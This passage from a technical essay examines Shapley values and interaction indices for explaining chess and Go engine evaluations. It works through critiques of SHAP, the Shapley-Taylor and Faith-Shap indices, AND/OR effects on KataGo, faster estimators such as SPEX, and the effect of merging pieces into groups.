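Later papers extended the result. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one in functions with any number of variables. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that with four or more features, an irrelevant one can have the largest value. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva looked at decision trees published by other researchers. In one for diagnosing meningitis, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 151 of the 768 possible inputs, or about 20%.

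#### Applying the test to the board

Chess meets some of the conditions of these results, since a piece is either present or absent and White either has a mate or doesn't. But Huang and Marques-Silva average over the values of missing features, whereas removing a piece always sets it to "absent", so their proofs don't cover removal directly.

Even so, irrelevant pieces can have nonzero Shapley values here. In the position with one knight, the knight's presence guarantees that there is no mate on h7, whatever else is removed. This is the only such explanation, so the queen and bishop are irrelevant, but each has a Shapley value of 1/6. Averaging instead of removing would only reduce this to 1/12. Huang and Marques-Silva report that in their initial experiments, replacing missing features with a fixed baseline, as removal does, produced far more of these cases than averaging. They left the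 details to future work.

An engine's score is a number, so someone must decide how close two scores have to be to count as the same result. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) uses a similarity predicate, a yes-or-no test of whether two outputs are close enough, to apply the criticism to continuous models. On a chessboard, the test might be whether White's probability of winning changes by no more than five percentage points. A stricter limit would generally make more pieces relevant, so which pieces count as irrelevant would depend partly on an arbitrary choice.

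The leave-one-out value is better than the Shapley value at giving irrelevant pieces 0, but worse at giving relevant pieces a nonzero value. If removing a single piece changes a yes-or-no result, that piece must be relevant, so an irrelevant piece always gets 0. With one knight, the values of 0, 0 and −1 agree exactly with relevance. With two knights, each guarantees on its own that there is no mate, so both are relevant, but both get 0, whereas their Shapley values are −1/2.

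#### Is it a refutation?

Huang and Marques-Silva criticize a looser claim than Shapley's null player axiom, that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets zero. They quote a version of it from a 2010 paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, which helped introduce Shapley values to machine learning. They have not found an error in Shapley's theorem, because the null player axiom doesn't apply to the queen, which changes v when it joins the bishop.

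One objection is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things, so they need not agree. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that when an irrelevant feature gets the largest Shapley value, they can't see what meaning that value could have that wouldn't mislead people. For the mate on h7, at least, the values have a reasonable meaning. The queen and bishop are irrelevant to the guarantee that there is no mate, but they create the threat that ties the knight to f6, and a player would want to know about that threat.

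More recently, the critics have blamed the characteristic function instead of the Shapley formula. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws "solely" to that choice, and *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes functions that give zero to all irrelevant features and no others. But calculating the new scores is NP-hard (no known method is fast in every case), even for a type of logic circuit whose ordinary Shapley values are quick to compute.

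For the chess examples, one such function sets v(S) to 1 if having the pieces in S on the board guarantees that White has no mate, whatever happens to the other pieces, and to 0 otherwise. With one knight, every coalition that includes it has a value of 1, so the knight gets 1 and the queen and bishop get 0. With two knights as the only players, either one guarantees this, so each gets 1/2. Adding pieces to S can't remove the guarantee, so positive and negative contributions never cancel.

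These values are tidier, but they no longer show that the queen and bishop threaten anything. They would also be hard to estimate by sampling, because missing a single board in which White has a mate is enough to make a guarantee wrong, while missing one board usually changes an average very little.

#### Errors in the software

The 2023 paper on inadequacy also compared the SHAP software with exact calculations on six small datasets. The software ranked all the features correctly for only 113 of 3,200 inputs (3.5%). For about 30% of the inputs, it put more than eight pairs of features in the wrong order. Some of these pairs may have had nearly equal values, so a small error could swap them.

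This is a problem with the approximation and doesn't affect the argument about relevance. Spinnato used a sampling program from the same software. His values for the two rooks and the queen agree with an exact calculation, but the rankings on his larger boards are harder to check.

### What the values leave undetermined

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) ask whether someone who sees only the attributions can work out how a model behaves. Their main theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP. Completeness corresponds to the efficiency axiom and means that the values add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference value, while linearity corresponds to the additivity axiom.

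The theorem shows that such a method can do no better than random guessing on some questions about the model. To see why, suppose a model has a single input x that ranges from 0 to 10, its output at x = 5 is 0.8, and its average output is 0.5. A complete method has to give x the whole difference of 0.3. It gives the same 0.3 whether the output is rising or falling at x = 5, because in either case the output at other values of x can bring the average to 0.5. Someone who knows only the attribution can't tell whether a small increase in x would raise the output.

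The theorem has two main conditions. The class of possible models must be rich enough to allow this kind of adjustment, which Bilodeau and colleagues say neural networks easily satisfy. The features must also be continuous or have more than a few possible values. A piece that is either present or absent has only two, so the theorem doesn't apply to piece removal. If there is only one such piece, for example, its Shapley value is exactly the effect of removing it. This objection would no longer hold if the features were the locations of the pieces, with up to 64 squares for each.

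*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) responds that the theorem concerns complicated functions. It proves separately that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. The paper presents this result as the bleaker of the two, but it also proves that attributions to groups of features can succeed where those to single features fail.

Two chess pieces are enough to show a simple version of the problem. In the table, v is 1 if the side that owns the pieces achieves its goal and 0 if it doesn't. The middle row is an invented case in which each piece gets the side halfway to its goal.

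| Pair of pieces | v with neither | v with one | v with both | Shapley value of each | Effect of losing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White's queen and bishop, which mate only together | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Two pieces that contribute separately | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Black's two knights, either of which stops the mate | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The Shapley values are the same in every row, but the effect of losing one piece is not. The first side loses all its value, the second loses half and the third loses none. No one could recover these differences from the Shapley values, even if an engine had calculated them perfectly. For ten pieces, ten Shapley values summarise the evaluations of 1,024 boards.

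Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. To measure the effect of losing one piece, one can calculate its leave-one-out value. To find out whether two defenders are covering for each other, one can remove both and compare the result with removing each alone. With 30 non-king pieces, there are 435 pairs, so checking the full board, every single removal and every pair takes 466 evaluations, or about 47 seconds at Spinnato's rate of 0.1 seconds each. These evaluations would reveal that the knights on f6 and g5 do the same job, but they would miss the overlap among three defenders that could each stop the mate alone, because removing any two would still leave one.

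## Can interactions between pieces be measured instead?

Measuring interactions can distinguish the three pairs of pieces that have identical Shapley values. When scored from the perspective of the side that owns the pieces, the interaction is +1 for White's queen and bishop, because neither achieves anything alone, and −1 for Black's two knights, because the second one is redundant. It is 0 for two pieces that contribute separately.

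When other pieces are involved, the joint effect of pieces i and j can depend on which of the others are present. If the pieces in T are already on the board, the joint effect is

$$\Delta_{ij}(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)$$

The interaction between pieces i and j is how much more i adds to the score when j is on the board than when j is absent. Suppose three black pieces guard h7, any one of them can stop the mate, and v is 1 if White can mate and 0 otherwise. With the third guard on the board, the interaction between the other two is 0, because White has no mate with or without them. With the third guard gone, it is +1, because adding either of the other two lowers v from 1 to 0, and adding the second then changes nothing. The average over both boards is +1/2, whereas removing pairs from the full board gives only the first value, 0.

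### Three ways to average

An interaction index assigns a number to each set of players, usually up to a chosen size such as two. The game theorists Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens published the Shapley interaction index in 1999, building on earlier work by Guillermo Owen on pairs. For a set S, it averages the joint effect of S over the coalitions T that might already be present:

$$\mathrm{SII}(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-|S|)!}{(n-|S|+1)!}\,\Delta_S(T),\qquad \Delta_S(T)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(T\cup L)$$

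The weights come from random orders, as they do for the Shapley value, except that the members of S arrive together. In the position with White's queen and bishop and Black's knight on f6, the joint effect of the queen and bishop is 1 if they arrive before the knight and 0 if they arrive after it, because White then has no mate. The two orders are equally likely, so the pair's index is +1/2.

The queen and knight have a joint effect of 0 if they arrive before the bishop and −1 if they arrive after it, because the queen then adds 1 without the knight and 0 with it. Their index is the average of the two, −1/2, and the bishop and knight have the same index.

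Each index also measures how much one piece changes the other's Shapley value. The queen's Shapley value is 1/2 if the bishop is always on the board and 0 if it is always off, so the index for the queen and bishop is +1/2. The queen's value is 0 if the knight is always on the board and 1/2 if it is always off, so the index for the queen and knight is −1/2.

The Shapley values of the single pieces already add up to v(N) − v(∅), so the values that the Shapley interaction index gives to pairs are additional and do not divide up that total. The index also counts larger interactions more than once, because an interaction among t pieces adds 1/(t − 1) of its size to every pair it contains. If ten pieces produce an effect of 1 only when all ten are present, each of the 45 pairs gets 1/9, and the pair values add up to 5.

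*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) proposes an index that avoids this inflation. If the chosen maximum size is two, a single piece gets only what it adds to the empty coalition. A pair gets its own interaction plus an equal share of every larger interaction that contains it. For example, an interaction of 1 among ten pieces adds 1/45 to each of their pairs. The scores for all single pieces and pairs add up to v(N) − v(∅).

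The drawback is that the score for a single piece leaves out what it does together with other pieces. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) illustrates this with 11 people who each contribute 1 unit to a task. The task needs at least two people, and every pair loses 0.1 units through poor cooperation. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each person 0, because nobody can do the task alone, and gives each pair +0.1, which has the wrong sign because pairs cooperate poorly.

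Their own index, Faith-Shap, gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091. It chooses the numbers E for sets of up to ℓ players so that their sums come as close as possible to v across all coalitions. It minimises

$$\sum_{S}\mu(S)\Bigl(v(S)-\sum_{T\subseteq S,\;|T|\le \ell}E_T\Bigr)^2,\qquad \mu(S)\propto\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

and must match v exactly for the empty and full coalitions. With ℓ = 1, the result is the Shapley value. With ℓ = 2, the best fit spreads each larger interaction over both the pairs and the single pieces in it.

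For the mate on h7, the three indices give:

| | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor, up to pairs | Faith-Shap, up to pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Bishop | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Knight | −1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Queen and bishop | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Queen and knight | −1/2 | −1/3 | −1/2 |
| Bishop and knight | −1/2 | −1/3 | −1/2 |
| Sum | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Faith-Shap gives the knight +1/6, although the knight never helps White. This compensates for the two pairs at −1/2, which would otherwise exaggerate the harm the knight does. Adding the Faith-Shap numbers for the pieces and pairs in a coalition gives the right v for the empty and full boards but is off by 1/6 for the other six coalitions. The Shapley-Taylor sums are exact for single pieces but off by 1/3 for every pair. A reader therefore has to interpret each list as a whole.

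The indices can give conflicting results about whether pieces cooperate. Suppose White attacks a pawn with three pieces and any two of them are enough to win it. The Shapley-Taylor index credits the win entirely to cooperation, giving each attacker 0 and each pair 1/3, whereas Faith-Shap gives each attacker 1/3 and each pair 0. The Shapley interaction index also gives each pair 0, which Dhamdhere and colleagues criticize using the example of a majority vote.

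If the Shapley-Taylor index were calculated only for single pieces and pairs, it would value each single piece by what it adds to a board with only the two kings. This is a weakness for chess, because a lone knight or bishop can't force mate, so its individual value would be about zero in every position.

All of the indices still depend on reduced positions, in which some pieces have been removed. In Spinnato's example with two white rooks against a black queen, the Shapley interaction index of the rooks is −0.25, as if they got in each other's way. That is the average of −0.47 without the queen and −0.04 with it, so the rooks hardly interact in the actual position. The value without the queen is much lower because one rook already wins there, and a second adds almost nothing.

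### Effects that need every piece, and effects that need any one

The interactions defined earlier are AND effects, because each applies only when every member of its set is present. They are awkward for describing redundancy. It takes three of them to describe how Black's two knights affect White's score (−1 for each knight and +1 for the pair), and seven if there are three guards.

An OR effect appears as soon as any member of the set is present. A single OR effect of −1 describes the two knights, and one is also enough for the three guards. Zhou and colleagues added OR effects to their study of Go because they considered AND effects alone too simple for the game. Their method divides v into two parts and calculates one kind of effect from each:

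$$I_{\text{and}}(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v_{\text{and}}(T),\qquad I_{\text{or}}(S)=-\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v_{\text{or}}(N\setminus T)$$

Someone must decide how much of each score belongs to each part. Zhou and colleagues start with half in each and add an adjustable amount p to one half while subtracting it from the other:

$$v_{\text{and}}(S)=\tfrac{1}{2}v(S)+p_S,\qquad v_{\text{or}}(S)=\tfrac{1}{2}v(S)-p_S$$

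An optimisation program then chooses every p to minimise the sum of the absolute values of all the effects. This favours explanations with few non-zero effects. For the two knights, the sum is 3 with AND effects alone and 1 with the OR effect, so the program would choose the OR effect.

The division doesn't affect the Shapley values, because Zheng and colleagues proved that OR effects are also split equally. The single OR effect of −1 gives each knight −1/2, as before.

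The patterns themselves do depend on the division. Ten stones form 1,023 non-empty sets, each of which can have an AND effect and an OR effect. That gives 2,046 numbers to choose and only 1,024 scores to reproduce, so many combinations would fit the scores perfectly. Zhou and colleagues choose the one with the smallest effects, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. This choice makes the result easier to read, but it doesn't show that KataGo's network uses those patterns internally.

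### Ten stones on KataGo's board

Zhou and colleagues made 1,024 boards from each position by varying ten stones and fixing the rest. They wanted to know whether a few patterns could account for KataGo's scores on these boards. Members of the same group had earlier proved that, under certain conditions, well-trained networks usually encode few interactions. One condition is that the output should fall steadily as more of the input is removed. In Go, removing a black stone often raises White's score, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether a Go network meets the conditions, so they measured the effects directly.

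They counted an effect as salient if it was larger than 15% of the largest effect on the same board. They reported that 80% to 85% of the effects were negligible before they corrected for KataGo's flattened scores on unbalanced boards. After the correction, more than 90% were small across 50 positions. About 100 to 250 patterns usually remained for each board.

These percentages are weaker evidence of sparsity than they appear, because the method produces zeros whatever the scores are. Minimising the sum of absolute sizes is a linear programming problem, which always has a best solution with no more non-zero numbers than equations. Here there are 1,023 equations, one for each board's difference in score from the board without the ten stones. At least half of the 2,046 effects can therefore be zero even if the scores are random. The 15% cutoff would remove more. Running the same program on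 randomly shuffled scores would show how much of the sparsity comes from KataGo.

The method also allows for noise in the scores. An AND effect among ten stones is calculated by adding and subtracting 1,024 scores, so if the scores have independent errors of the same typical size, the effect's typical error is 32 times as large. To limit this, the program can change each score by up to 0.38 in log-odds before it calculates the effects. A change of that size can move White's chance of winning from 50% to 59%, which many players would consider a real difference.

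Zhou and colleagues then checked whether the effects reproduced KataGo's scores on all the reduced boards, and found a close match. But their formula for this check adds up every effect, not only the salient ones, so the sum has to match apart from the adjustments the method itself makes. A match using only the 100 to 250 salient patterns would be better evidence that a short explanation is enough, though it still wouldn't show whether removing stones was the right way to define v.

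Ten stones are also a small part of a middlegame. They form 45 pairs, while 100 stones form 4,950. A pattern that depends on one of the fixed stones appears to involve fewer stones than it does, just as the mate on h7 seemed to need only White's queen and bishop until the black rook on f8 was counted as a player.

A pattern's size affects how useful it is for teaching. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which three patterns of three stones from one board also work on another, but a pattern of eight stones does not. They regard large patterns as specific to one game and think the network may have memorised them. They also describe a version of the method that penalises patterns of six or more stones more heavily, so some of the preference for small patterns would again come from the method.

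### What the Go players made of the patterns

A list of 100 to 250 patterns is too long to study, so Zhou and colleagues looked for groups of stones that recurred in many of them. With guidance from professional players, they marked 50 such groups. They gave each group a single attribution, the sum of its shares of the effects of all the patterns that contain the whole group. Attributions are in log-odds and positive values favour White, so +1 would raise White's chance of winning from 50% to 73%.

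Many of the results made sense to the players. In one game, adding a certain white stone to a group lowered the group's attribution, and the players agreed that the stone was of little use. In another, replacing white stone 2 with white stone 5 raised a group's attribution. The players explained that stone 5 protected four other white stones, while stone 2 did much less. In a third game, the attribution fell when white stone 2 joined stones 1, 3 and 8. The players said the shape was already strong enough without it, so White had wasted a move.

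Other results puzzled the players. In the third game, stones 6, 7 and 8 had an attribution of +1.00, while stones 3, 6 and 7 had −1.15. If the numbering is the same as in the second game, where stones 1 to 5 are white, then stones 6, 7 and 8 are all black, yet together they favoured White. In a fourth game, stones 1, 2, 3 and 4 had +1.34, but replacing stone 4 with stone 9 changed this to −1.71. Zhou and colleagues present such cases as possible new insights into the game. The values could equally come from the method itself or from KataGo's errors on unfamiliar boards, and the players offered no explanation that would help decide between these possibilities.

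The agreement is also weak evidence, because the players co-authored the study and interpreted the attributions after seeing them. In a stronger test, independent players would rank the groups before seeing any numbers.

The readings about useless stones also have a problem, because a fall in attribution doesn't show that White wasted a move. The attribution of four stones leaves out every pattern that contains only three of them, so it can be lower than the attribution of the three even if the fourth stone does nothing. For example, if stones 1, 3 and 8 had a single pattern worth +1 and stone 2 had no effect, the attribution would be 1 for those three stones and 0 for all four.

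### Faster estimates

Zhou and colleagues stopped at ten stones because of the computation needed to evaluate every coalition. Until recently, methods for estimating interactions handled only about 20 features. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) raised this to about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter and searching for those.

SPEX measures interactions mainly in text. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score each word separately give "never" and "fails" positive values, as if each were praise. SPEX identifies the two words together as a double negative. On movie reviews and questions about written passages, it reproduced a language model's outputs up to about 20% better than methods that score words separately.

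SPEX doesn't search for AND effects. A previous algorithm did, but Kang and colleagues say that it failed in practice because the alternating sums amplified noise. SPEX uses Fourier coefficients:

$$F(T)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,v(S)$$

The Fourier coefficient of a non-empty set T is half the difference between the average score of coalitions with an even number of T's members and the average score of those with an odd number. Errors in individual scores tend to cancel in these averages. SPEX chooses which features to hide according to an error-correcting code. Such codes are normally used to recover a message from a noisy signal, and SPEX uses one to recover the important sets from the scores.

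A function with few AND effects may have many Fourier coefficients. The mate on h7 has two AND effects, but all eight of its Fourier coefficients are non-zero, each with a magnitude of 1/8. A board with 30 pieces has about a billion coefficients, so eight non-zero ones would still be very few. But a mate that required ten particular pieces would have 1,024 non-zero coefficients, each with a magnitude of only 1/1,024. Tactics that depend on many pieces at once may therefore be hard to find with this approach.

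Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) note in *ProxySPEX* that SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for 100 features. At Spinnato's rate of 0.1 seconds per evaluation, that would take 33 minutes. ProxySPEX matches SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth as many runs. It relies on a pattern they found in movie reviews and image captions. When a set of features had one of the largest Fourier coefficients, usually more than 80% of the sets formed by removing one feature did too.

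Boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees into one prediction, learn this kind of structure easily. ProxySPEX fits the trees to a sample of scores, then calculates the Fourier coefficients of the trees rather than those of the original model. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy.

Chess may suit this method in one respect. In Fourier form, an AND effect has a coefficient for every subset of its members, so a mate that needs several pieces would show the same regularity. The amount of computation also looks manageable. Butler and colleagues used at most 8n log₂ n runs for n features in their experiments, which for 30 pieces is about 1,180 evaluations, or two minutes at Spinnato's rate.

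The sampling is a greater concern. ProxySPEX draws all coalitions with equal probability, and with 30 pieces, about 96% of coalitions leave between 10 and 20 pieces on the board. The trees would learn mainly from boards with roughly half the pieces missing. They could predict those boards well but still be wrong about boards with one or two pieces missing, which matter most to a player.

Work in 2026 has focused on accuracy. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) estimates Shapley values from a small selection of Fourier terms, each involving an odd number of inputs. Terms involving an even number cancel out of the Shapley value, so the method can ignore them.

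In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026), Thies, Baniecki and colleagues also fit trees to sampled scores, but they calculate the trees' interaction indices directly instead of through Fourier coefficients. They then estimate the indices of the remaining error and can add these as a correction. On 54 datasets, their method had lower errors than ProxySPEX and an earlier regression method, with both few and many evaluations.

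The correction sometimes made the estimates worse for sets of three or more players. Its random error grows quickly with the number of players and the size of the sets. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 players, so a chess position with all 30 non-king pieces is just outside that range.

None of these faster methods appears to have been tried on chess or Go; the experiments used text, images, tables and graphs. Zheng and colleagues applied AND and OR effects to Go in 2025 and reported that the results agreed with players' understanding, but they were studying how to credit groups of stones, not how to find interactions with fewer evaluations. Chess would be a good test because the exact answer for a position with ten or fewer non-king pieces takes at most 1,024 evaluations, so researchers could check every estimate against it.

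## Why does treating several pieces as one unit change the answer?

Players usually think about pieces in groups, such as a battery (two pieces lined up to attack along the same line), a pawn chain or, in Go, the shape that several stones make. A Shapley calculation can credit such a group by treating it as one merged player, which is present or absent as a whole. The merged player's value often differs from the sum of its members' values, and merging also changes the values of pieces outside the group.

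In the position with the threatened mate on h7, the queen and bishop have Shapley values of 1/6 each, or 1/3 together, and Black's knight has −1/3. If we treat the queen and bishop as one player, there are only two players and two orders. When the pair joins first, it adds 1 and the knight then subtracts 1. When the knight joins first, neither adds anything. Averaging over the two orders gives the pair 1/2 and the knight −1/2, although the position and the evaluation of every board have not changed.

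Merging the queen and bishop rules out two of the six original orders, the ones in which the knight joins between them. White has no mate at any stage of those two orders, so they contributed only zeros to the averages.

### Which interactions cause the difference

Consider an interaction among a pieces inside the group and b pieces outside it. Before merging, the Shapley value splits it equally among all a + b pieces, so the group's members get a/(a + b) of it in total. After merging, the interaction needs only the merged player and the b outsiders, because the merged player brings all its members at once. There are now b + 1 equal shares, and the group gets one of them. The change in the group's share is

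$$\frac{1}{b+1}-\frac{a}{a+b}=-\frac{b\,(a-1)}{(b+1)(a+b)}$$

This is zero if a is 1 or b is 0. Merging therefore affects the group's share only for interactions that involve at least two group members and at least one outsider, and it always reduces that share.

| Members involved | Outsiders involved | Group's share before merging | Group's share after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
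| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1 | 4/5 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1/2 | 1/5 |

Suppose a chain of four pawns shuts in the enemy king, but only if a bishop guards the last escape square. If each piece counts as a separate player, the four pawns together get 4/5 of the credit and the bishop gets 1/5. If the chain counts as one player, the chain and the bishop each get half.

A smaller share can raise the group's value if the interaction is negative. The queen and bishop keep all of their own +1 interaction, while their share of the −1 interaction with the knight falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

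Merging pieces can also reverse the sign of their combined credit. Suppose that the queen and bishop together add 0.6 to White's score when the knight is absent but lower it by 0.4 when the knight is present, because the knight can trap the queen. Suppose also that no other combination of pieces affects the score. The interactions are then +0.6 for the pair and −1 for all three pieces. The queen's and bishop's separate Shapley values add up to 0.6 − 0.67, or about −0.07, while the merged player gets 0.6 − 0.5, or +0.1. The battery therefore appears slightly bad for White when its pieces are credited separately and slightly good when they are merged.

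Merging pieces can change the other pieces' values even when the group's total stays the same. If the black rook on f8 is a fourth player in the original example, the queen and bishop get 1/12 each. If they are merged into one player, they get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, the same total. But the rook's value rises from 1/12 to 1/6, and the knight's falls from −1/4 to −1/3.

### Zheng, Deng and Zhang's explanation

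Zheng and colleagues define a conflict of attributions as a difference between a group's Shapley value as a merged player and the sum of its members' Shapley values. They think these conflicts are unavoidable because there is no generally accepted way to divide an input into variables, so they try to find the cause instead of forcing the values to match.

To do this, they introduce a new attribution for a group G:

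$$\psi(G)=\sum_{T\supseteq G}\frac{|G|}{|T|}\bigl[I_{\text{and}}(T)+I_{\text{or}}(T)\bigr]$$

The group gets a share of every AND or OR effect that involves all its members, in proportion to their number. It gets nothing from effects that involve only some of them. Zheng and colleagues then prove that

$$\sum_{i\in G}\phi_i=\psi(G)+\sum_{\substack{T\cap G\neq\varnothing\\ T\not\supseteq G}}\frac{|T\cap G|}{|T|}\bigl[I_{\text{and}}(T)+I_{\text{or}}(T)\bigr]$$

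They conclude that the conflict comes from effects that cover part of the group but not all of it.

The algebra is correct, but ψ(G) is not the merged player's Shapley value, so the theorem doesn't explain the conflict as the paper defines it. In the running example, both interactions contain the queen and the bishop, so ψ(G) for the pair is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. This equals the sum of their Shapley values, so under the theorem there is no conflict, but the pair's Shapley value as a merged player is 1/2.

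When two pieces are merged into one unit, their combined share changes only because of effects that involve both pieces and at least one piece outside the group. An effect that involves only one of the two gives the group the same share before and after merging. The theorem therefore attributes the change to the wrong effects, since it classifies those that involve both pieces and an outsider as free of conflict.

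Zheng and colleagues' introductory example shows this too. It has effects among variables {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4}, and the group consists of 1 and 2. Their theorem attributes the conflict to {2, 3, 4}, but the group gets 1/3 of that effect whether or not 1 and 2 are merged. Only its share of the {1, 2, 3, 4} effect changes, from 1/2 to 1/3.

The next table compares the three ways of valuing a pair, from the point of view of the side that owns it. The values are not in the paper, but they follow from its formulas.

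| Pair | Sum of Shapley values | Merged player's Shapley value | Zheng and colleagues' attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen and bishop, with Black's knight as a third player | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Two pieces that contribute 1/2 each, separately | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two knights, either of which stops the mate, written as one OR effect | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| The same two knights, written with AND effects only | 1 | 1 | −1 |

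In the second row, two useful pieces receive zero credit as a group because they don't work together. That credit may be useful to someone studying teamwork, but it doesn't measure what the pieces are worth.

The last two rows describe the same board with the same evaluations. With AND effects only, each knight has an effect of +1 and the pair has an effect of −1, but only the −1 covers the whole pair. If half the score goes to each kind of effect, the attribution is 0. The rule that minimises the total size of the effects would choose the OR version, so in practice the method would give +1. But the sign depends on a preference for short descriptions, not on anything the engine calculated. A merged player's Shapley value doesn't depend on that preference, because it comes directly from v.

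The attribution also depends on which pieces are included in the group. Zheng and colleagues prove that a group gets zero if any member never affects v. Adding an idle white pawn on a2 to the queen and bishop would therefore reduce the group's attribution from 1/3 to 0, whereas merging all three pieces into one player would still give that player 1/2.

### Measuring whether a group belongs together

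Zheng and colleagues' three measures of a group's faithfulness may be more useful than the attribution. Each runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the members' effects usually involve the whole group. The measure R compares two parts of one member's Shapley value, the part from effects that cover the whole group and the part from all other effects. R′ does the same but adds up the sizes of the effects, so that positive and negative ones can't cancel. Q applies the second approach to the whole group:

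$$Q(G)=\frac{\sum_{T\supseteq G}\frac{|G|}{|T|}\bigl(|I_{\text{and}}(T)|+|I_{\text{or}}(T)|\bigr)}{\sum_{T\cap G\neq\varnothing}\frac{|T\cap G|}{|T|}\bigl(|I_{\text{and}}(T)|+|I_{\text{or}}(T)|\bigr)}$$

In the running example, Q is 1 for the queen and bishop, 0.57 for the queen and knight, and 0.5 for all three pieces. A chess player would probably also choose the queen and bishop as the natural unit. But merging them raises the pair's value from 1/3 to 1/2, so a perfect Q score doesn't mean merging is harmless.

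Zheng and colleagues tested the measures by training neural networks on 20 artificial functions with known interactions. Some of the groups they checked appeared in these interactions only as a whole, some only in part, and some both ways.

| How the group appears in the true interactions | Average R | Average R′ | Average Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only as a whole | 0.944 | 0.936 | 0.948 |
| Both ways | 0.471 | 0.608 | 0.590 |
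| Only in part | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.013 |

These results are good but not surprising, because the formulas guarantee values of 1 in the top row and 0 in the bottom row for a network that has learned the function perfectly. The experiment shows that the networks learned the functions well and that the program could recover the interactions, but it doesn't show that a high score means a better explanation.

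The results for real text are less clear-cut. In a film review, the phrase "mesmerizing performances" had a Q of 0.743 with the language model BERT-large. "Rivaling blair", which cuts the film title "Blair Witch" in half, had 0.425. The natural phrase scored higher, as it should, but someone would have to decide how high a score must be for words to count as a unit.

For Go, Zheng and colleagues again used KataGo's value network and ten selected stones. Some candidate groups were classic shapes that professional players marked, and others were sets of stones with the strongest interactions. They hired five expert players to compare the results with their understanding of the game. They left out groups of more than six stones because these often had a negligible effect and probably reflected noise.

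Some of the groups from the network did not fit the players' intuition. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people judge a shape by looking a few moves ahead, while the network has learned long-term regularities from many more games. That's possible, but they don't test this explanation against the alternative that KataGo misjudges boards with missing stones. The players said they had learned something from the patterns, which is encouraging but doesn't show that what they learned was true.

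Anyone reproducing the Go results should check the signs in the formulas. Zhou and colleagues (2023) give the difference between the group's attribution and the sum of its members' values the opposite sign to the later theorem. The later theorem is right. For example, when two pieces contribute 1/2 each and the group's attribution is 0, the difference is 0 − 1 = −1, but the 2023 formula gives +1. However, the later paper adds the average score for each imbalance of stones, while Zhou and colleagues subtract it. Adding it would double the effect of the imbalance instead of removing it, so the plus sign is probably a misprint.

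### Merging the players or adding up their values

Researchers who explain other kinds of models also have to choose between merging features and adding up their Shapley values, and several argue that adding is a mistake. Their best example is a category such as marital status. Many models can't use a category directly, so programmers replace it with yes-or-no columns, one for each possible answer. People explaining these models often add up the columns' Shapley values.

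Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021), in *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, prove that merging the columns that encode a category gives the same Shapley value as the original category, whereas adding up the columns' separate values generally doesn't. Merging also gives the correct values for the other features. In a test on census data with four categories, the two methods ranked the features differently for 10% of 5,000 people. For one person, education was important when they added up the values but not when they merged the columns. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls adding up the encoded values "a common misconception".

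Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, make a similar argument about credit scoring. A lender can record late payments as counts of short and long delays, or as counts of all delays and long delays, and both versions contain the same information. In their example, the borrower has 40 long delays and no short ones, and either the delays or a third feature is enough to bring the predicted probability of default close to 1. With the first version, the Shapley values for late payments add up to 1/2. With the second, they add up to 2/3, because two features now record the same 40 delays and each gets 1/3. If the two late-payment features are merged into one player, that player gets 1/2 in both versions.

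These arguments are convincing when the group existed before its parts. Marital status was one fact about a person until a programmer split it up, so an explanation should give the same answer with or without the split. But the queen and bishop in a battery are separate pieces on the same diagonal, and the opponent can capture one without the other. Adding their individual credits gives a valid total for the pair when each piece can be absent on its own, while merging them gives the pair's credit when both are always present or absent together.

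Chains in Go are closer to the marital status example. Stones of one colour on neighbouring points form a chain, and the opponent captures the whole chain or none of it. Treating a chain as one unit therefore produces reduced positions that resemble the result of a capture, unlike removing its stones one by one.

In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) recommend merging for practical reasons as well. They divide the features into groups and calculate Shapley values only for the groups. Reducing 50 features to 5 groups cuts the number of terms in the formula by a factor of more than 10 trillion. In chess, dividing 30 non-king pieces into six groups of five would give 64 coalitions, which an engine could evaluate in about 6 seconds at Spinnato's rate of 0.1 seconds each.

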